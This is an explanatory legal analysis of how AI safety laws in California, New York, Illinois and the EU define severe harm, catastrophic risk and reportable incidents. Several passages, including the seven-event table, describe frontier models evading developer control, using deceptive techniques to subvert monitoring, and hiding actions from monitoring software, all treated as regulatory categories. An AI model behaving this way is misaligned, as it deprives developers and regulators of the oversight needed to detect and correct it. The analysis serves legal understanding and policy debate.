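# Planning for AI catastrophes and reporting AI incidents: how the law defines severe harm for each

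## What is the difference between planning for a harm and reporting an incident?

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These laws require the companies that build it to assess and manage defined risks before any harm occurs (a planning duty) and to tell a public authority about defined events after they happen (a reporting duty). Lawyers call planning duties *ex ante* and reporting duties *ex post*.

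The duty to plan for harms and the duty to report incidents both need a severity threshold, meaning the amount or kind of harm at which the duty applies. Thresholds are needed because companies cannot plan for every conceivable mishap and authorities could not use a report on every one. The AI laws therefore define severe harm separately for planning and for reporting, and the two definitions rarely match.

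California's law, SB 53, is the model for the other two states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is much broader and covers everyday software, such as tools that sort job applications, as well as the most capable models.

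### A chemical plant's two duties

Chemical safety illustrates the two duties. Suppose a plant keeps chlorine in a large tank near a town. Its owner has to work out the worst case, in which the tank empties within minutes while the wind blows towards the houses. The owner estimates how far the gas would travel and how many people live within that distance, then installs sensors and barriers and rehearses an evacuation. Most plants will never have such a release, but the owner plans for it anyway because the harm would be too great to wait and learn from experience.

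Suppose a valve leaks and one worker goes to hospital. This is nowhere near the worst case, but the owner has to report it. The report lets the authority investigate, and if several plants report leaks from the same make of valve, the authority can warn all the other plants.

A harder case is a valve that fails while a backup holds, so that nobody breathes any gas. Safety specialists call this a near miss, meaning an event that could have led to the harm but did not. Whether the owner must report it depends on whether the rule applies when safety equipment fails or only when somebody is hurt. Engineers can learn the same lesson from the faulty valve under either rule.

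### Four parts of a severity definition

Any definition of severe harm must specify the kind of harm, its amount, its causal link to the technology, and how certain the harm must be. The plant's two duties differ on most of these points.

| Part of the definition | What it settles | The plant's worst-case plan | The plant's accident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Which harms count | Death and injury in the town | Injury to anyone, including staff |
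| Amount | How much harm is enough | Many people at once | One person |
| Causal link | How the harm must connect to the technology | A release from the tank would cause it | A release from the tank caused it |
| Certainty | Whether the harm must be possible, likely or actual | Possible | Actual |

The same four parts can be used to compare the AI laws. The laws differ in the kind of harm they cover. All of them include death and physical injury, but what counts as property damage is less clear. Under SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full statute. The EU's list of reportable harms also includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a recruitment tool that illegally screens out women could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. Neither of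 California's two definitions includes anything comparable.

A law can define the amount of harm with a number or a description. Catastrophic risk, the term SB 53 uses for planning, covers only single incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A hundred separate incidents with one death each would not meet the threshold, even if their causes were similar.

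The causal link matters because an AI system is seldom the sole cause of harm. If diagnostic software misreads a scan and a doctor then prescribes the wrong drug, the software harms the patient indirectly, through the doctor's decision. The EU's definition covers harm to which an incident "directly or indirectly leads", which is broad enough to include such a case. SB 53's planning definition instead covers harm to which the developer's conduct would "materially contribute". Neither phrase requires the AI to be the sole cause.

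The sharpest difference between planning and reporting is how certain the harm is. Planning duties cover harm that could happen, usually excluding far-fetched risks; in SB 53 the risk must be "foreseeable and material". Reporting duties mostly cover harm that has happened. Near misses, in which harm was likely but did not happen, fall between the two.

A company can be sure that somebody was hurt and still be unsure why. Under the EU's reporting rule, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the harm must have happened, but the provider doesn't have to prove its cause before reporting. It must report once it has established either a causal link between its system and the serious incident or a reasonable likelihood of one.

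### Who the laws bind

The American laws apply to developers who train large models. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big corporate group counts as large.

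Few companies qualify. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models had exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

The duty to report incidents covers more companies than the duty to plan for harm. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they manage catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer must report what SB 53 calls a "critical safety incident". Singer and Phillips-Robins describe reporting as a duty on large developers, perhaps because the statute's penalty clause provides fines only for them. A start-up with modest revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical safety incident to California,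 but would face no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) now uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. The legislature originally defined large developers by computing power and switched to revenue in a later amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The New York law still differs in that it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because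 developers of the most advanced models offer them nationwide.

In the EU, the main party is the provider, who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, whether for payment or for free. Two groups of providers matter here.

One group provides high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they serve as safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this second category. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so an AI feature that only makes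 a product more convenient does not qualify on that ground. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements, including incident reporting, to the separate machinery regulation.

The other group provides general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Systemic risk is the Act's planning term for large-scale risks tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

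A single company can fall under all of these rules. If it trains a very large model in San Francisco and has enough revenue, it is a large frontier developer. If it also sells access to that model in Europe, it is a provider of a model with systemic risk, and if it builds a recruitment tool on the model for European employers, it is a provider of a high-risk system too. It could then have to check one event against several definitions to decide whether to report it.

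### The laws and their dates

| Law | Planning term | Reporting term | Authority that receives incident reports | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
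| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Catastrophic risk | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Serious incident | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems | Reporting: August 2, 2026. Planning: December 2, 2027 (listed uses) or August 2, 2028 (regulated products) |
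| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

DLA Piper (2026) confirms the start dates of the three American laws. As of October 2026, only California's law is in effect, and the first reports to New York and Illinois are still months away.

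Illinois will require large developers to report critical safety incidents a year before it requires them to have a framework for preventing those incidents. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The statute delays the requirements for the frontier AI framework and for the independent audits that check compliance until January 1, 2028. It sets no separate date for incident reports, so that duty begins when the Act takes effect. Most large developers will already have a framework in 2027, because California requires one.

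The EU's Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for their providers, including the duty to manage risks. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and guidance were late, several national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

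The postponement does not cover Article 73, the reporting rule. On paper, providers of high-risk systems have therefore had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2026, well over a year before they must comply with the planning rules. Although the text does not say so outright, Article 73 probably applies to almost no systems yet, because the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. The Omnibus also exempts most systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design later changes significantly.

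Where a high-risk report goes also depends on who built the underlying model. Providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The Omnibus makes an exception for many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of these systems report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, which then passes the information to a national authority. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a competitor using another company's model would normally report to a national authority.

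Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, except for the provision on fines for their providers. Formal enforcement began a year later, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Omnibus did not change either date.

The mismatch is clearest in California's SB 53, the only American law of this kind in operation. A large frontier developer must plan for its model carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision and causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the model started such an attack but failed before it harmed anyone, the developer might have nothing to report. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 lists, three require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. But a loss of control that injures one person is reportable, even though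 one injury is far below the planning threshold.

The legislature's stated purpose makes it more puzzling that the law requires developers to plan for one set of harms and report another. Its findings, which AGORA reproduces with the statute, describe incident reporting as a way to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A failed attack would seem to be good evidence of an emerging risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the high bar for reports reduces the burden on companies but may leave governments with less information for dealing with future harms.

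## What must be planned for and reported under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

SB 53 may not require developers to report a failed attack that could have caused a billion dollars in damage. The law defines catastrophic risk by how much harm a model could do and how it would do it, but a critical safety incident, which developers must report, usually requires harm that has already happened. New York and Illinois copied both definitions almost word for word, so the same analysis largely applies in all three states.

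### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's activities will "materially contribute" to harm on a large scale. The activities are developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

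- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The Act gives no probability for either, so nobody can tell from the statute whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass poisoning is material. Developers have to make the first judgment themselves, and each large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic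 risk.

The list of activities extends the definition to models the public has never used. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, decides not to release it, and keeps it on a poorly guarded server. If thieves copied the model and used it to make a pathogen, the way the laboratory stored it could materially contribute to any resulting deaths. A large developer would have to plan for that risk even without deploying the model.

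Deaths and serious injuries appear to count towards the same total of more than 50, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 21 would pass the threshold. Casualties and property damage do not combine, so an attack that seriously injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

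Property can be tangible or intangible, which presumably includes data and money in bank accounts as well as buildings. Because section 22757.16 excludes lost equity value, an attack that destroyed $400 million of a company's data and cut its share value by $5 billion would count as $400 million. It is less clear whether lost sales or the cost of rebuilding a network are "damage to, or loss of, property". These can make up much of the cost of a cyberattack, so whether they count could determine whether an attack passes $1 billion.

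"Single incident" has no definition either. One corrupted software update that shut down 200 hospitals on the same night would probably be one incident. A model that broke into 200 hospitals one after another over a year would be harder to classify.

Human oversight matters for some of the listed conduct but not for the rest. Expert-level help from a model with a weapons project counts even if a terrorist is fully in charge of the project. Cyberattacks and other crimes count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to attack a payment network and approved every step himself, the risk might not be "catastrophic", even if the damage could reach $2 billion, because he was supervising the model. The text supports that reading, but it would also support California in arguing that a criminal's supervision is not the kind of oversight the legislature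 had in mind, or that the model evaded its developer's control when it ignored its safeguards.

Most simple mistakes by a model fall outside the definition, however many people they kill. For example, if a model running a chemical plant misjudged a temperature and caused an explosion that killed 60 workers, it would not have helped anyone make a weapon or evaded anyone's control. The definition's list of crimes would not cover the explosion either, because it includes murder but not manslaughter.

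The Act also explicitly excludes three kinds of risk. First, developers need not plan for harm from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The other source cannot be a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. Second, the Act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover lawful military use. Third, it excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This third exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

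### The four critical safety incidents

**Interference with model weights.** Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), if death or bodily injury results. A minor injury to one person is enough to require a report, but financial loss alone is not.

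The Act does not require a death to follow directly from the theft of a model's weights. A thief who copied the weights in January might use the model to poison somebody in August. But the developer would probably discover the theft long before the poisoning and might never learn that the two were connected.

The Act also gives developers 24 hours to warn an authority, such as the police, of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this duty has the same gap, because it applies only to what is already a critical safety incident. A developer that knew terrorists had stolen its weights and were about to use them would have no duty under this provision until the terrorists injured somebody.

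SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in California's Labor Code, define this category more broadly. They also count weight theft that leads only to property damage or loss, and they apply to all foundation models, not just those above the computing threshold. The broader definition does not add to what a company must report, but it does expand who is protected. The protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works only on preventing thefts that would cause only financial loss could qualify.

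**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** A developer must report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Property damage can make an event reportable only under this category. This is also the only category whose threshold for harm, if it has one, comes from the definition of catastrophic risk used for planning.

**Loss of control.** A developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The Act does not define loss of control. The planning definition refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that the model did something to escape. The reporting category may be broader, because a developer could also lose control through its own error, for example by deleting the credentials it needs to shut a model down. As with weight theft, one minor injury is enough and property damage does not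 count.

The remaining category, deception of the developer, requires no harm. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so it does not cover a chatbot that lies to a customer. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

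The exception for evaluations keeps routine safety tests out of the reports. If researchers design a test of whether a model will lie to its monitors, and it does, they do not have to report it. But if the model unexpectedly lies to its monitors during a test of its hacking skills, the exception probably does not apply, because the researchers did not design that test to elicit lying.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found uncertainty about each one. Deception is hard to establish when it depends on what an AI agent intended, because a model that gets around a restriction may be hiding something or may be using every available means to finish its task. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest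 to meet.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes the duty to report depend on information that the report is meant to produce. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the public is in more danger, until somebody has investigated.

The Act also does not specify what the risk must have "increased" from. If a developer had already concluded that its model was likely to evade monitoring, it might argue that an actual evasion revealed nothing new. A developer that had thought evasion less likely would have a weaker argument for not reporting the same behavior. "Increased" could instead mean higher than the risk from earlier models, which would treat the two developers alike.

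### How much harm must a materialized risk cause?

The category for harm from a catastrophic risk gives no number and can be read in two ways. It could cover only harm that itself exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Or it could cover any harm from an event that could foreseeably have caused harm on that scale.

Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack without supervision and destroys $900 million of property. The developer had assessed such attacks as a catastrophic risk because they could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. On the high reading, the risk did not materialize, because the damage stayed below the $1 billion threshold. On the low reading, the risk materialized when the model launched the attack, and the $900 million in damage is harm that resulted.

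Arnold and Llerena adopt the high reading without discussing the alternative. The definition strongly supports their reading, because a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above the threshold, and a risk of losing $1 billion has not come true if the loss is smaller. The neighboring categories also refer to "death or bodily injury", which suggests that the legislature would have written a low threshold here if it had wanted one.

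The low reading relies on the grammar of the phrase. It makes more sense to speak of harm "resulting from" the materialization of the risk if the materialization is the attack than if it is the catastrophic harm itself. The Act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to keep authorities informed of emerging risks. The high reading serves that purpose badly. Arnold and Llerena complain that governments would learn little new from reports confined to mass harm.

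But the low reading could make many small events reportable. If a developer has identified autonomous cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk, it might have to report one that corrupts $500 worth of files. The low reading would also make the loss-of-control category partly redundant, since the definition of catastrophic risk already includes evading control. The high reading seems stronger on the wording alone, though the instruction to construe the Act liberally gives a court some room to choose the low one.

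Both readings carry over the rest of the planning definition, so this category cannot make a harm outside that definition reportable, although another category might. One awkward result is that a disaster nobody could have foreseen might not be reportable under this category, because only a foreseeable risk can be a catastrophic risk. The supervised cyberattack and the chemical plant explosion might not be reportable under it either.

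California's Act provides no obvious way to settle the question without a court ruling or an amendment. The only regulations it mentions would let Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. The California Department of Technology must review definitions every year and recommend updates, but only for the terms that determine which models and developers the law applies to, which don't include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident."

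### Seven events under both definitions

The seven events in the table are invented. Each involves a model above the computing threshold and a large frontier developer that could have foreseen the risk. All dollar amounts are for property damage.

| Event | Does the harm pass the planning threshold? | Must the framework address the risk? | Must the developer report the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights but never use them, and nobody suffers harm | No | Yes, through security for unreleased weights | No |
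| Thieves copy the weights and use the model to help poison one person, who dies | No | Yes, through security for unreleased weights | Yes: weight theft resulting in death |
| A model running a laboratory robot evades its operator's stop command, and the robot breaks a technician's arm | No | Only if a similar failure could cause catastrophic harm | Yes: loss of control causing bodily injury |
| A model attacks a payment network without human supervision and causes $900 million in damage | No | Yes, because a similar attack could exceed $1 billion | Unclear: no on the high reading, yes on the low one |
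| A model carries out the same attack and causes $1.2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | Yes, on both readings |
| A model gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent, and police seize it before anyone releases it | No | Yes | No |
| During ordinary work inside the company, a model hides its actions from monitoring software, and nobody suffers harm | No | Yes, as circumvention of oversight | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

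Only the $1.2 billion attack clearly meets both definitions. The poisoning and the broken arm are reportable even though they fall far below the planning threshold. The broken arm would be reportable even if no one could foresee the robot hurting 50 people.

The unused weights and the nerve agent show the opposite. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. A theft shows that those protections failed, but the developer has no duty to report it unless it leads to an injury. The two thefts in the table could be identical except for what the thieves do later, which the developer cannot control and may not discover.

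The nerve agent is an even starker case, because the planning definition lists helping to make such a weapon as one of its dangers. The developer has to assess whether its model could give this help and describe how it would prevent the model from doing so. If the model helps someone anyway and the police intervene in time, none of the reporting categories applies, even though the developer's precautions failed. The developer would have to report the event if the group had released the agent and killed 60 people.

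The only difference between the two cyberattacks is $300 million in damage, and the total may take months to work out. Suppose the first estimate is $700 million and the final one is $1.1 billion. Under the high reading, the attack would become reportable only when the estimate passed $1 billion, possibly long after the model had stopped. Under the low reading, the developer could report at once, whatever the final cost.

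The developer's safety team must plan for the hidden actions in the last row, because the framework has to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Even if no incident report is due, the state might learn something about the problem from the developer's regular summaries of internal-use risk. But those summaries describe assessments, and the Act does not require them to list individual events.

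The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a large developer has to prepare for small reportable injuries as well as catastrophes. But the framework's main requirements, to assess and reduce risk, cover only catastrophic risk. A developer could comply by having a procedure for reporting the technician's broken arm, without ever assessing whether the robot was likely to break it.

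### Wording in New York and Illinois

All three enacted laws define a critical safety incident the same way. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists the same four categories as California's law in the same order, with only trivial changes such as letters in place of numbers. The Illinois General Assembly used the same language. The definitions of catastrophic risk also match, including the exclusions, and New York and Illinois both exclude lost equity value in a separate provision. The uncertainty over the $900 million attack therefore also applies to the New York and Illinois laws.

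The differences are in the surrounding provisions, such as the meaning of "deploy". All three laws exclude giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Illinois also excludes access for research. This probably has little effect on what counts as a catastrophic risk, because that definition also covers developing, storing and using a model. Illinois also leaves out California's reference to the computing power a developer "intends to use". A company partway through its first very large training run is plainly a frontier developer in California. In Illinois, its status depends on the words "initiates the training of", which probably lead to the same result.

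The reporting duty also begins at a slightly different point in each law. California's deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the full amended Act, the developer need only have learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same test. If a company knew its model weights had been stolen and had good reason to suspect the thieves had used the model to injure somebody, it would probably have to report in New York and Illinois before it had proof. In California, it could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident.

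Two other provisions of the New York Act could affect how the definitions work. One lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident, which could matter when thieves or users misuse a model. The other covers rulemaking authority and might let the state clarify uncertain terms without waiting for a court.

Illinois uses the same definition of the weight-theft category for its whistleblower protections as for its reporting duty, so an employee responsible only for preventing thefts that cause financial loss has a weaker claim to protection there than in California.

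New York's original RAISE Act made safety incidents reportable if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could have covered the theft of a model's weights before anyone used the model. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies existential risk, argued that the act closed a loophole in California's bill. She called the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag for authorities and for the public", because a stolen model can lead to the injuries that must occur before California requires a report. The amendment replaced New York's original article with California's definitions, so a theft that harms nobody is no longer reportable in New York either.

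## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

If a frontier model causes one death in California, its developer has to report the death only if it resulted from interference with the model's weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act doesn't limit reports to particular routes to harm. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction or other incident is serious if it causes one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly:

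- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation;
- somebody infringes obligations in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a single death or serious injury is enough. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents, while providers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a separate article and the Code of Practice.

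### The Commission's unfinished guidance

The Act leaves many of these words undefined, and DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that the vague terms make it hard to set up a reporting process. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret them. Latham & Watkins noted in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) that the draft still had numerous placeholders, and expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026.

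That date has passed, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a Commission statement that lists the guidance among the documents planned for 2026. Until the final version appears, nobody can tell which objections the Commission has accepted. Spain's AI supervisor has issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. The September 2025 draft is still the best evidence of the Commission's views, but it doesn't bind the courts.

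The Commission reads "incident" broadly, as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. Its examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Almost any failure would qualify, so a provider's duty to report usually depends on the harm that follows.

### How serious must the harm be?

The Commission adapted its list of serious harms to health from its guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, and temporary or permanent impairment of a body part or its functions. A broken arm would presumably qualify, but a bruise would not. California's threshold for injury is lower because any "bodily injury" is enough, though only if it results from the theft of model weights or a loss of control.

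The threshold for infrastructure is much higher because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission would count a disruption as serious if it threatened lives, destroyed key infrastructure or disrupted social and economic activities. It would count a disruption as irreversible if, for example, the operator had to rebuild physical infrastructure, could not reliably restore essential records, or lost a power substation that would take years to replace.

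Disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident on its own. If software that balances an electricity grid fails and a whole country loses power for two days, the disruption is serious, but it is not irreversible if engineers restore the power and nothing needs rebuilding. The blackout would then be a serious incident only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as the death of a patient on a ventilator. If the provider can't yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the Commission wants an initial report within the two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents.

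The Act itself sets no minimum severity for infringements of fundamental rights. Unlike the other three parts of the definition, this one omits the word "serious", so read literally, a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant could be a serious incident. The Commission reads the provision more narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds.

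The Commission wants a filter because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action from them. But the definition doesn't include the words "on a large scale". A rejected applicant could argue that the legislature left out "serious" on purpose, because any infringement of fundamental rights is serious in itself. The Commission can reply that the defined term, "serious incident", suggests that trivial infringements don't count. That is a reason to exclude minor infringements, but not to exclude a grave violation of rights because it has only one victim.

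Article 73 also sets a short deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines partly as conduct that is *likely* to harm people's collective interests in several member states. The Commission requires a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well, so this provision does not make near misses reportable, although the definition alone would seem to cover some of them.

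The draft's only numerical threshold for harm concerns property. The Commission would treat damage as serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This minimum produces odd results because it rises with the price. If an AI system wrecked a €400 bicycle, the loss would exceed the €20 minimum, but €2 million of damage to a €50 million bridge would fall short, at 4% of the price, even if the bridge had to close for months.

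The Commission might avoid the first result, because it says that seriousness should generally depend on the scale and monetary value of the harm. The second result is harder to avoid if the 5% minimum applies "in any case". A percentage of the purchase price also makes little sense for property that nobody bought, such as a company's own data. SB 53 expressly counts intangible property, but its threshold is a billion dollars.

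The Act doesn't define serious environmental harm either. The Commission refers to EU laws on environmental liability and crime, under which the relevant factors are the earlier condition of the environment, the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Reversibility is only one factor, so a chemical spill that a company could clean up might still be reportable.

### What does "indirectly" cover?

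Under the Commission's but-for test, an AI system caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The test can be met even when someone else's decision comes between the system's error and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the candidates who remain.

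The draft limits this broad test to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors. Both limits matter because providers often blame users when something goes wrong. A doctor who trusts a wrong result is making a foreseeable error, and the Commission's own examples treat such cases as indirect causation. But uploading the wrong patient's scan is probably the sort of error the Commission wants to exclude.

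One of the Commission's examples is confusing because its outcome would not be reportable under the rest of the draft. A credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable, so a lender refuses them a loan. This shows how an AI system can indirectly cause a bad outcome, but the refusal doesn't injure anyone or damage property, and a single refusal is not a large-scale infringement of rights. Latham & Watkins took this and the other examples as signs that the reporting duty would be broad.

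Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes a single system, a single failure and a simple chain of cause and effect, a criticism they had already made in the Commission's consultation. They argue that some of the most serious risks come from interactions between AI systems. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. They want the guidance to state that such interactions can produce unexpected behavior.

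The but-for test can handle some of these cases. If two systems interact and the harm would not have occurred without both, each one caused it, and each provider may have to report. The test works less well if either system alone would have caused the same harm, because each provider could say that its system made no difference. A provider may also be unable to find out how another company's system behaved. The proposed clarification would help with these cases, but it would not make the fuel prices reportable, because fuel pricing is not among the Act's high-risk uses and higher prices are not obviously one of the four harms.

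### Incidents that other laws already cover

A serious incident under Article 3(49) is not always reportable under Article 73. Several industries already have to report accidents under other EU laws, and Article 73 often requires them to report only fundamental rights infringements.

If a high-risk AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, its provider need not report deaths or injuries under Article 73, because the medical-device rules cover them. The Commission takes a similar view of systems used in critical infrastructure and of some used by financial companies. Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73 altogether. The draft still lists machinery among the products it covers, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery out of the Act's main regime.

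The Commission gives the example of an infrastructure system that cuts power to low-income areas because it uses a stand-in for household income to decide who gets electricity. The provider would have to report this as discrimination. Oddly, the provider would have nothing to report under Article 73 if the same system permanently destroyed a substation, although the Act's definition expressly includes irreversible damage to infrastructure. That part of the definition would hardly ever lead to a report, because providers of the systems most likely to cause such damage would be exempt from reporting it.

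The Commission reasons that infrastructure operators already report disruptions under two other directives, NIS2 on cybersecurity and CER on the resilience of critical services. Those directives are broader in one respect, because they also cover some incidents that could have caused a severe disruption but did not. But they require the operator to report, and the operator may not be the company that built the AI. Article 73(9) exempts only providers that are subject to equivalent reporting rules. A software company that sells a tool to a grid operator might not be subject to such rules, in which case the Act's wording suggests that it should still report. The final guidance should correct the draft, which overlooks this difference.

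### A missed diagnosis and a late fire engine

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read chest scans. The software marks a scan as clear although it shows a blood clot in the patient's lung. The doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home, where she collapses. She spends two weeks in hospital.

The misclassification is an incident, and the hospital stay is serious harm to health. Whether the software caused the harm depends on what the doctor would have done with a correct result. The software indirectly caused the harm if he would probably have treated the clot in time, but not if he discharged the patient without looking at the result. If he used the software on a child although the provider sold it only for adults, the answer depends on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen that use.

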